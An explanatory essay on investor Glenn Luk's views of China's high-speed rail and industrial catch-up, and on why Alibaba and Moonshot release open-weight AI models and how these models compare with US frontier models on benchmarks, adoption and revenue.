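# Glenn Luk and Chinese open-weight AI models beyond DeepSeek

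## Who Glenn Luk is and how he analyses Chinese industry

Glenn Luk is an American investor and former technology entrepreneur who comments on China's economy, mainly on X and in his newsletter, *reading, writing & investing*. His most detailed work is on China's high-speed railways, and he argues that they are a sounder business than critics suppose. He also writes more broadly about how Chinese companies that start far behind foreign rivals catch up. That argument is relevant to China's AI developers, several of which, including Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), give away models that are expensive to train. DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad. Its R1 model alarmed investors so much in early 2025 that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in American stock-market history. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford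 HAI policy brief on the rest of the field, describes Chinese-made open-weight models as "unavoidable" in global competition.

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, but usually keeps the training data and code private. Users can access a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Software connects to such a service through an API, a paid connection for sending requests to a model that someone else runs. Hosting a model means running it on one's own or rented computers to answer requests. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, which matters when the developer cannot meet demand. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had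 exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. It planned to publish the weights a week later, which would let other organisations host K3 themselves. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only the stronger model's answers, so it can be done with closed models too.

The fullest account of Luk's career and thinking is Manifold's *Glenn Luk* (2024), a ninety-minute podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. Luk grew up in suburban New Jersey, in a family with ties to Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and was programming an Apple II at nine or ten. He had planned to go to Silicon Valley in 2000, but after the dot-com crash he joined Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong, where he spent three years on mergers, mostly for state-owned oil, gas and power companies. In 2004 he moved to New York and joined the technology group of Investcorp,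 a Bahraini private-equity firm, where he looked at semiconductors and telecom equipment before moving on to software. Ten years later he and some friends started a company to help Americans understand and buy health insurance, timed to the Affordable Care Act. Since then he has mostly invested in and worked with smaller technology firms.

His years as an investor seem to have shaped him most. He told Hsu that an investor has to be right, because "you gotta put your money where your mouth is". This leads to his complaint that economists try to reduce a country of 1.4 billion people to a few high-level metrics. He forms a view of the whole economy, then breaks it down by sector, region and social class until the numbers correspond to something physical.

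Luk's approach depends on Chinese statistics being informative, and he thinks they mostly are. He accepts that officials smooth the headline growth rate, for instance by adjusting the inflation assumption behind it. But he thinks the detailed series are compiled by "bean counters" who make mistakes and count the wrong things but have little motive to lie, since hardly anyone outside the industry cares about steel output per head. That is a reasonable assumption, and he tested it on one sector.

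### The high-speed rail analysis

Luk liked trains and had ridden Taiwan's high-speed line in 2007, but he was "frankly very, very skeptical" when mainland China began building its own network. The usual view was that China invests too much and that state companies allocate capital badly, so a vast state railway had to be wasteful. A fatal crash near Wenzhou in 2011 seemed to support this view, and Luk held roughly the same view for several years.

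Luk changed his mind after reading the railway's published accounts. After the crash and a run of corruption allegations, the government turned the railway ministry's business into a company, China Railway, which borrows from banks and sells bonds to the public. Because it sells bonds, it has to show investors its books, which it began doing in 2013. The accounts were in Chinese, and Luk suspects that few people with a passing interest in trains would ever translate them. He came to them late himself, then went through the income statement, balance sheet and operating data and checked them against critics' claims.

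Luk first looked at whether people were riding the trains. Nearly all the cost of a railway comes before the first passenger, so empty seats are about the worst thing that can happen to it. He found that use of the network bottomed out around 2015 and 2016, just after a second wave of lines had opened, and then improved until 2019. A new line adds all its track on opening day but gains passengers over years, so average use can fall during a building boom even if ridership is growing on every line. The pandemic then emptied the trains. He found the rebound most convincing, because ridership recovered to about 92 or 93 percent of where the earlier trend would have put it.

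On the income side, many critics counted only ticket sales and left out what China Railway earns from catering, advertising and renting station space to shops and restaurants. Luk knew this model from the MTR, Hong Kong's metro company. He told Hsu that a famous Chinese economist, whom he did not name, had left the property side out of a critical analysis. He sees the same model in Asian food markets, which he said "don't make money on the food" but by renting stalls to vendors who want the crowd. His habit of asking what other income a cheap product brings in is also useful for free AI models, since some developers sell cloud computing or subscriptions alongside them. Luk himself has not drawn this parallel.

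Finally, Luk looks at fares. A private owner would set them to maximise profit. According to Luk, China Railway sets them only high enough for total income to cover running costs and maintenance and repay the debt at 3 to 4 percent interest. A ticket from Beijing to Tianjin cost about 58 yuan in 2009, and some fares on the route are still lower than that, although household incomes have since tripled or quadrupled. On this account, the return on the investment goes to passengers as cheap travel and to everyone else as cleaner air and emptier roads. A thin profit is therefore weak evidence of whether a line was worth building. Counting these wider benefits also makes the case for the railway harder to refute, because they are difficult to measure, as Luk concedes, and almost any line could be justified if enough of them were counted.

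He relied on the World Bank for an outside check, since it financed four of the early lines and saw their books as a lender. He recalled its report, *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), as putting maintenance costs at 1.8 to 2.3 million yuan per kilometre a year. On the present network of more than 45,000 kilometres, that would come to roughly 80 to 105 billion yuan annually, a large but predictable expense. The Bank's involvement is good evidence that nobody invented the figures, but weaker evidence about lines that opened later in poorer places.

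Critics have focused on the later lines. Caixin's *Do We Really Need to Be Worried About China’s Rail Network?* (2019) examines the argument of Zhao Jian, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, that the network carries too few passengers per kilometre of track for its debts. Zhao called those debts a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Lu Dadao, one of China's most senior economic geographers, goes further in Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says leading economic geographer*, blaming oversized and underused lines for weakening public finances.

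A news summary, Slashdot's *China's Trillion-Dollar Bet on High-Speed Rail Transformation*, put the rail operator's debt and other liabilities at nearly $1 trillion, with $25 billion a year going to debt service. Luk gave revenue as "something like 200 billion" and earnings before interest, tax and depreciation as 70 billion, without naming a currency. He very probably meant dollars, since in yuan the maintenance bill alone would take nearly half of revenue. If so, earnings cover the annual debt service nearly three times over. But they are only about a fourteenth of total liabilities, and they leave out depreciation, which on a railway is a real cost that someone eventually has to pay.

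Luk seems right that the railway is in no danger of sudden collapse, but national totals cannot show whether China should have built the last third of it. The same news summary describes profitable trunk routes such as Beijing to Shanghai alongside rural lines with few riders. In Fushun County, in Sichuan province, stations designed for thousands sit largely empty. Luk's own rule is to break China down by region, but the rail figures he gave Hsu were national. He has begun to answer this, saying of infrastructure in general that Beijing spread it "peanut butter style" across the country so that rich provinces would subsidise poor ones. He accepts that this reduced growth somewhat. He also limited his claim to the existing network, which he called "largely self sufficient"; new lines still need new debt. China is still building, and *Connecting up the country* (Wain-Williams, 2026) describes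 a government that puts connectivity ahead of profit while the debts mount.

### How Chinese companies catch up

Luk's account of how Chinese companies catch up begins with telecom equipment. Around 2005 and 2006, Investcorp had invested in a Texas software company, and people at its meetings worried about the Chinese firm Huawei and national security. They also dismissed Huawei as a company that copied its American rival Cisco and would never catch up. Luk watched Huawei prove them wrong over the next fifteen years. It came late to 3G, the third generation of mobile networks, roughly caught up with 4G and took the lead in 5G. He told Hsu that solar power and electric vehicles had since followed the same path, and that "it's potentially happening with chips".

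Luk proposes that the mechanism is learning by doing. Engineers who take a foreign product apart and reproduce it pick up the skills to design the next one. Factory work also teaches skills, on a much larger scale, which in his telling is why Chinese policymakers were so keen to take on work that rich countries no longer wanted. Luk considers these skills the most important driver of long-run growth, although they don't appear in trade statistics as wages and exports do. He thinks the United States lost these skills because they pass from mentor to apprentice, and once American companies had moved production abroad, first to Korea and Taiwan and later to China, there was no next generation on the factory floor to teach.

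Luk also attributes changes in Chinese industry to changes in workers' schooling. By his figures, at least 95 percent of China's largest birth cohort, the people born around 1985 and 1986, never went to college. They worked in export factories and later in construction. Now 10 to 11 million graduates of colleges and vocational schools enter the workforce every year, and companies such as the carmaker BYD hire them by the tens of thousands. Luk dates the shift from property towards advanced manufacturing to about ten years before the interview, well before the property slump made it obvious.

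Huawei, solar panels and electric cars had all succeeded by the time Luk listed them in 2024, so anyone choosing examples then would have picked them. A fair test would count how many of all the industries Beijing was promoting in 2005 caught up, and Luk gave no such count. The mechanism he proposes doesn't fully make up for this. Millions of graduates and a culture of learning on the job are available to every Chinese industry, so they cannot explain why some shot ahead and others did not, and predicting the next case would require that explanation.

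Hsu mostly agreed with Luk in the interview and never raised this objection, so Luk did not answer it. He did make one forecast that could turn out wrong. In 2024, when most commentators thought China had built too many electric-car factories, Luk thought that capacity would have to grow fivefold over the next fifteen years. By his reckoning, that meant adding the equivalent of South Korea's entire car output every year until 2033. Because he made this forecast before the result was known, it is a better test of his thinking than another retelling of Huawei's story.

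Jonathan Pelson, a technology executive who wrote a book on the contest over 5G, explains Huawei differently. He told Kuo (2023), in *‘Wireless Wars’*, that telecom equipment "has always been about scale", and that customers gain more from a supplier's size than from its inventions. Learning and scale usually come together, so Huawei's history alone can't separate their effects. The difference matters for judging newcomers, because if Pelson is right, they need a very large market before anything else, and skilled engineers without one may not get far.

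A writer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes in an essay that Beijing has tried for years to fix its economic imbalances by steering investment into technology, and judges that this is "unlikely ever to be successful", because the economy depends too heavily on investment to avoid a slowdown. Luk has written a series of newsletter essays on this over-investment thesis. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a country can produce the world's leading carmakers and still grow slowly.

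### What he has said about AI

AI comes up only in passing in the 2024 interview. Hsu, who has an AI start-up, asked for introductions to possible clients, and Luk said "Yeah, definitely". Luk later described how China Railway uses big data and machine learning to plan maintenance, and added, "I'm not sure if it's really AI". Neither man discussed a Chinese AI lab, which is unsurprising for April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek's R1 made such labs famous in the West.

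Hsu's notes for the episode link to the X account @GlennLuk and to a rail essay in *reading, writing & investing*, which confirms that both are Luk's. His later work has kept to his established subjects. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 133 issues, and the recent ones deal with borrowing by Chinese local governments, the over-investment thesis and whether Chinese households consume too little. On 17 July 2025 he discussed railways again on another podcast, in China Tech Talk's *China's High Speed Rail* (2025). No statement by Luk about Qwen, Moonshot or open weights has come to light, so there is no basis for calling him bullish on Chinese AI. However, he posts much of his commentary on X, where a passing remark is easy to miss.

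The "potentially" about chips is the closest he has come, and later events have partly supported him. Huawei launched its Ascend AI chip in 2018, but wide deployment began only in 2024 and grew through 2025, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an overview by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Cambricon and Baidu make competing chips. American export controls, in force since 2022, make the growth harder to interpret, because Chinese labs that cannot freely buy Nvidia's best products have a strong reason to buy local chips even if they are worse. In 5G, by Luk's account, Huawei took the lead outright.

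## Why Alibaba and Moonshot publish their model weights

Luk has not publicly explained why Alibaba or Moonshot gives models away, so this section relies on the companies and on people who follow them closely. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. Most American firms recover that kind of money by charging for use. A firm that publishes its weights loses the exclusive right to sell access to the model, but it can still sell access, as well as other things that people want more of once the model is free. The paper's claim that firms cannot make money from models that anyone can download is therefore too strong.

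Cloud computing is what economists call a complement to free models, because a company that downloads a model has to run it somewhere. Luk's examples of food markets and railway stations, which earn money from rent, work in a similar way, though he doesn't make the comparison himself. The comparison is imperfect because a vendor who wants the market's customers has to rent from its owner, whereas a company that downloads Qwen can run it on Amazon's computers, in which case Alibaba earns nothing.

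In a hypothetical example, a closed model has 1,000 customers, each worth $10,000 a year after the cost of serving them. The same model with open weights attracts 20,000 adopters, most of whom run it themselves or use another company's service. A few pay the developer to host it, and the developer earns a margin of $12,000 on each because they also buy storage and other services.

| Hypothetical case | Paying customers | Margin per customer | Total margin |
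|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Open, 5% of adopters pay the developer | 1,000 | $12,000 | $12 million |
| Open, 3% pay the developer | 600 | $12,000 | $7.2 million |
| Open, 5% pay, but rival hosts halve the margin | 1,000 | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Closed, but half the customers leave for a free rival | 500 | $10,000 | $5 million |

Opening the model brings in more money than keeping all 1,000 closed customers only if more than about 4.2 percent of adopters pay the developer. All of these totals are far below the cost of training. If 5 percent of adopters pay $12,000 each, the average is $600 per adopter, so the developer would need about 333,000 adopters to recover $200 million.

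### Alibaba

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, makes the complement argument. He told a summit in Dubai that Qwen was open but that Alibaba was earning money because people were "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure", according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) The company reported that cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the September quarter of 2025, and that AI-related revenue at least doubled year on year for the ninth quarter in a row. These figures don't isolate the effect of giving Qwen away, because Alibaba Cloud also hosts DeepSeek's models and sells access to closed Qwen models. Some of the growth would presumably have come anyway.

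Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, made the main decisions about opening Qwen. He explained them to the Chinese outlet LatePost in an April 2025 interview, which Pandaily published in English as *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. He expects models to become a basic input to business, like computing and storage, and he thinks free ones spread faster. A company can try a free model in its products without much hesitation. Its engineers then send feedback, and outside developers improve the model at no cost to Alibaba. Zhou gave the cloud and the models equal priority, because a weak model makes the cloud less attractive, and even a strong model is of little use on a slow or expensive cloud.

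The range of sizes fits this account. Alibaba published eight versions of Qwen3, and Zhou matched sizes to uses: 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) for phones, 8 billion for PCs and cars, and 32 billion for companies. A model running on someone's phone brings Alibaba Cloud no revenue. Publishing it makes commercial sense only if some developers who start with a small Qwen later rent computers to run a big one. For Alibaba, the result of the hypothetical example depends on the percentage who do, which the company has not published.

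Zhou also argued that staying closed is riskier because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. His examples were Android and Spark, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. He chose both after they had succeeded, which is also the weakness of Luk's list of Huawei, solar panels and electric cars. LatePost asked him about a less flattering theory from his former Microsoft colleague Harry Shum, that whoever is in first place stays closed and whoever is in second place opens up. Zhou talked about the benefits of openness and did not really answer the question.

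Alibaba's releases fit Shum's remark fairly well. According to IntuitionLabs, the company offered Qwen2.5-Max, its flagship of January 2025, only through its chat service and cloud API. It did publish the largest Qwen3 model that April. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that the company launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and claimed that its performance rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but did not release the weights. If closed models were as risky as Zhou said, Alibaba would have little reason to hold back its best one. More likely, it gives away models to attract developers and charges for the one that customers would pay most for. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models while keeping their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's article on Kimi K3.

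It is less clear how much of this Alibaba planned. Zhou described a consistent logic going back to 2022, when Alibaba launched ModelScope, a site for sharing models, and put nearly 400 of its own models on it just before ChatGPT appeared. Alibaba says on its website that it developed Qwen as part of its long-term investment in cloud and AI infrastructure. However, according to *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026), published in the newsletter Recode China AI, Qwen's predecessor was closed and Qwen itself was a side project that grew far beyond anyone's expectations. Both accounts can be partly true, because Alibaba was in the habit of sharing models before it had one that mattered commercially.

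Once Qwen mattered, the people running it came under more pressure. Lin Junyang, its technical lead, announced on X on 4 March 2026: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), the news rattled China's AI sector, and several colleagues reportedly resigned around the same time. Nobody has confirmed why he left. Recode China AI describes a reorganisation that would have split his team into separate groups for different stages of training, and friction over a senior researcher hired from Google DeepMind. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, also suspected the reorganisation was the trigger, but said he had not confirmed it.

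The newsletter also offers a commercial explanation, which is its author's interpretation and does not come from Lin. In this account, downloads no longer satisfied Alibaba's management, and Qwen now had to win paying companies and app users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was taking cloud business from Alibaba. Alibaba had also spent 3 billion yuan promoting its Qwen app over Chinese New Year without matching Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. An app with more users also needs more chips, which leaves fewer for research. At a staff meeting after the resignation, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, apologised for communicating badly about the shortage of computing power. The team that makes the free models competes for chips with the parts of Alibaba that charge customers, a drawback the hypothetical example leaves out.

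The newsletter predicted that Alibaba would invest less in open models after Lin left. Withholding Qwen4-Max does not confirm this, because Alibaba already had an established practice of keeping its top model closed. It had withheld Qwen2.5-Max thirteen months before he resigned.

### Moonshot

Tsai contrasts companies like Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from cloud computing to apps, with developers that have only a model to sell. He thinks the latter have trouble making money from open models. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is a fair description of the difficulty facing Moonshot, a Beijing start-up with no large cloud business.

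Releasing weights is an easy way for a company little known abroad to gain credibility. Anyone can download the model and check that it runs without connecting to another company's servers, which rules out the suspicion that it is a rival's model under a new name. This check can't rule out distillation, because the weights don't record where the training data came from. Publishing weights probably also helps with hiring, since engineers can examine a model before applying to the company that made it. But it also makes the team visible to competitors. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's programming model, reportedly left for Meta in January 2026.

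Publishing weights also helps Alibaba and Moonshot reach customers outside China. The essay *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* observes that strong rules prevent companies from sending certain kinds of data to Chinese servers, and that Chinese developers have too few chips to run a worldwide service on the scale of OpenAI's. A company that runs Kimi on its own machines sends no data to Moonshot. Still, Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, passes on a warning from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes about open models, that many companies refuse Chinese models even on their own hardware. These companies know that the weights cannot send data back, but they worry that a model trained on undisclosed data might introduce security holes into the code it writes, which inspecting the weights cannot conclusively rule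 out.

Even a willing customer needs a lot of equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one speaker worried that K3 cost more than earlier Chinese open models and that this would affect poorer countries. The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that the price wouldn't matter once the weights were out. That seems too optimistic. Free weights limit what Moonshot can charge, because other companies can offer the same model, but whoever runs it still has to pay for the machines.

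Those other companies are Moonshot's main commercial problem. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what IntuitionLabs describes as a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets people use and sell software with almost no conditions. Moonshot's version requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name Kimi K2 prominently, but they owe no fee. A rival host can therefore undercut Moonshot without having paid anything towards training. Later Kimi models may have different terms.

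Moonshot partly addresses this by selling access to its models before publishing their weights. It released K3 in mid-July 2026, with the weights due on 27 July. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the company's API on 23 October at $2 per million input tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) and $10 per million output tokens, with the weights promised by 4 November (Willison, 2026). At those prices, summarizing a 100,000-token novel in 2,000 tokens would cost about 22 cents. Moonshot kept its promise, so it was the only company that could offer K3.1 Pro for twelve days.

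Even twelve days of exclusivity could matter, because sales may be concentrated just after a launch. City News Service reported that Moonshot took in more revenue in the 20 days after launching an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, than in all of 2025, though that is hard to judge without knowing its 2025 revenue. The report credits low prices and a tool that set up an AI assistant in one click, neither of which depends on having the model exclusively.

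Hosting can be very profitable in theory. DeepSeek's published figures for its own service implied a gross margin of about 85 percent. In his LatePost interview, Zhou called this an idealised calculation because a real cloud provider cannot choose which customers to serve when demand peaks. Moonshot had this problem after the K3 launch, when it halted new subscriptions, and that will matter to businesses that need a dependable service.

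The chip shortage reduces the revenue Moonshot gives up by releasing its weights. Suppose that in the hypothetical example it has chips for only 600 customers. Staying closed would then earn $6 million, not $10 million, and releasing the weights costs nothing as long as those 600 keep paying the same price, because Moonshot couldn't have served anyone else. A commentator interviewed by Scientific American expected large platforms such as Databricks to host K3, and said that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. This spreads the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines, but the revenue from the other machines goes to their owners. If Moonshot later gets enough chips, the hosts it helped establish will compete with it for customers it could have served itself.

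Alibaba needs enough Qwen users to choose its cloud, while Moonshot needs to keep its margin despite competition from hosts that had no training costs. Moonshot's reasons for publishing also weaken as its capacity grows. It seems more likely than Alibaba to close its best models if it is ever free to choose, although so far only Alibaba has done so.

### Rivals, chip controls and the state

Many people in the industry doubt that open weights are a good business. Recode China AI says that openness brings goodwill but does not bring in revenue as paid access does, and expects Chinese developers to face the pressure that pushed most American ones towards closed models. It quotes Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, who contrasted Databricks and Redis Labs, which made money from open software, with RethinkDB, a much-loved database company that shut down in 2016. Models are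 a harder case than databases. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers cannot sustain a model as they can a traditional open-source project, because hardware and energy make up a far larger share of the cost.

The objection assumes that a Chinese developer could have kept its customers by staying closed, and DeepSeek made that doubtful. A closed model from a second-tier company is worth very little when a comparable one is free, as the same newsletter concedes. In the last row of the table, which shows this case, the closed model loses half its customers and earns less than the open one does even at 3 percent. The timing also fits this explanation, since Moonshot and two other start-ups, Z.ai and MiniMax, moved towards open weights within months of DeepSeek's R1, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.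 Baidu, which had pursued a closed strategy, also began to publish some of its flagship weights, according to Stanford HAI. Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* describes Chinese developers as competing more fiercely with each other than with American ones. They might all earn more if they all charged, but a developer that started charging alone would lose customers to the others.

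Pressure from DeepSeek explains Moonshot's releases better than Alibaba's, since Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, well before competitors saw DeepSeek as a threat. Alibaba's cloud business is a better explanation for its releases.

An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argues instead that American export controls left Chinese companies short of the best chips and so forced them into cheap, open models, with no grand strategy behind it. Publishing weights, it says, meant the companies could draw on researchers around the world. American laboratories also use Chinese work. In Rest of World's *Can open-source beat OpenAI?*, an interviewee named Wang says that a training algorithm from DeepSeek is becoming the default in many of them.

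Chip controls don't explain very well why Alibaba and Moonshot publish their weights, though they explain why Moonshot ran out of capacity and probably why Chinese developers work so hard on efficiency. A company short of chips could just as easily keep its model closed, raise the price and serve the customers who pay most. The controls were in place long before Moonshot published a large model, and Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max even though it faces the same controls.

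State policy has the same difficulty as an explanation. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that China should "encourage open-source AI". In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan counts one line on open source, reads it as a restatement of existing policy, and notes that Xi ended by stressing readiness to change course as circumstances change. At the BRICS summit in September, Xi went a little further and proposed an open-source AI community, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). State media have been warmer still, and Chen and Gu call K3 a member of the "China team". This support makes publishing weights politically comfortable. But Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model two months after the BRICS proposal, which it would hardly have done if Beijing had ordered companies to publish everything.

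State subsidies are harder to rule out as an explanation than state orders. Artzi thinks it is probably impossible to tell how much Chinese developers depend on subsidies. With a subsidy, an open model would be worth releasing even if a smaller share of its adopters paid, and a company could keep publishing models that lose money. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Lambert considers it feasible that China will come to treat open models as it treated public infrastructure, with local officials competing to promote them. He says he is unsure about this, and he doubts whether orders from the top can produce good models.

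If he turns out to be right, Luk's reasoning about the railways would apply more directly than the comparison with food markets. One could defend a subsidised Kimi or Qwen the way Luk defends China Railway's thin profit, by counting what its users save. Luk has not made that argument, and he would lack the evidence he had for trains, since neither Alibaba nor Moonshot has published the costs and revenue of its free models.

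## How Chinese open-weight models compare with US frontier models

Luk is not known to have compared Chinese and American AI labs, but his account of Huawei suggests looking at whether latecomers that start by copying go on to take the lead. Chinese developers are a few months behind American ones in capability, ahead in some counts of use, and apparently far behind in revenue.

### Capability

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the natural model to compare, because Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that it was the highest-scoring open-weight model from any country on 3 December 2026. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it published results from 14 tests on its Kimi website. One was Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes realistic programming tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4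 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Developers choose which tests to publish and how to run them, so their own figures deserve some suspicion. But the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67 percent on the same test, slightly higher than Moonshot's own figure and the highest of any model the firm had tried.

Kimi's overall scores from Artificial Analysis are less favorable. The firm combines a range of tests into an Intelligence Index, on which Kimi scored 55 at launch, behind only Opus 5.5. Willison noted that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Four days later the firm replaced several of the tests, and Kimi's score dropped to 46 although the model had not changed.

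| Model | Older index, October 2026 | Newer index, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not yet released | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

The top two models came out in November. The score of 65 is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The score of 62 follows from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra. Kimi therefore went from three points behind the leader to 19 behind in about a month, and the change of tests accounts for nine of those points.

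One likely reason for Kimi's drop is that 60 percent of the newer index uses private questions or held-out answers. Public test questions can end up in training data, and a developer can tune a model towards them without meaning to cheat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

The newer index also added a test of scientific research work, on which Kimi scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63, so some of the drop may reflect a real weakness in science. But a weakness in science can't explain the coding results. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent and the best open-weight model, from DeepSeek, scored 28. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight elsewhere in the same article,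 so Kimi apparently scored no higher than 28 on FrontierCode, despite coming first on Terminal-Bench. FrontierCode sets a different standard, since working code can still be too messy to accept, but tuning to familiar tests is probably part of the explanation.

Raschka converted index points, which are hard to interpret, into days. He used another Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on one continuous scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the release of its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,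 was 177 days behind.

Raschka's figure therefore depends on how good Moonshot's model is, how long Moonshot waited to publish it and the date of the comparison. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through the API on 23 October, when it was about 52 days behind, and that number is better for judging Moonshot's engineers. That number still compares only public releases, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

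Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert judged that K3 had narrowed the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a much-debated six to nine.

Four months is a substantial gap at the current pace. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks AI models can complete. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months, which implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open one achieves the same success rate only on tasks of about seven hours.

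### Adoption

As of July 2026, Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face. The figure covers only models that people can download, so it excludes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It measures China's share of open-model downloads, not its share of the whole market.

Downloads are also a loose measure of use. An automated system that fetches a fresh copy of a small Qwen model every time it runs adds a download each time, while a bank that downloads Kimi once and serves 10,000 employees adds one. The counts also leave out downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site. Derivatives, the modified versions that other people build and publish, are better evidence of use because someone had to make each one, though many may have few users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than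 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, tracks the use of closed models as well as open ones. In July 2026 Chinese models held its top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). All five had open weights. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and none came from Alibaba or Moonshot.

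A ranking does not show market share, since five Chinese models with 8 percent each could fill the top five places while models from elsewhere handled the other 60 percent. Developers who use a marketplace are also more likely to shop around on price, and the count leaves out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it also leaves out people who run Chinese models on their own computers or pay a hosting company directly, so the omissions bias the count in both directions.

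Measuring usage in tokens favours models that write at length. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model produced 150 million tokens while completing the older Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. A customer who switched from a typical model to Kimi could appear to use AI 70 percent more without getting any more work done.

The OpenRouter ranking is good evidence that developers who are free to choose often pick Chinese models. The companies that refuse Chinese models are probably among the customers who would pay most. Some of them refuse for compliance or branding reasons, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

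### Revenue

Chinese models' tokens are cheaper, so their share of revenue is much smaller than their share of use. Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens are four times those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese models handled 60 percent of a marketplace's tokens and American models handled the rest at four times the price, the American models would bring in about 73 percent of the revenue. Some of the remaining 27 percent would go to the companies that host the Chinese models rather than to their developers.

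Actual sales are harder to compare. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). There is no equally reliable total for Chinese developers' overseas sales, and neither Alibaba's cloud revenue nor the reports of Moonshot's growth can substitute for one. But the price difference alone would leave a large gap, since the same volume of business at a quarter of Anthropic's prices would have brought in a little over $4 billion.

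Chinese competition could hurt American labs even if Chinese labs earn little from it. Axios describes a risk that the best American models will become expensive niche products. American prices have fallen a little. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below its predecessor, but American labs also compete with each other, and there is no evidence that the Chinese model Kimi caused the cut.

OpenAI also competes with Chinese labs on price. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro and scores 57 on the newer index, 11 points more than Kimi. Kimi keeps the advantages of open weights, but a customer who only wants a good model at that price through an API would do better with Sol.

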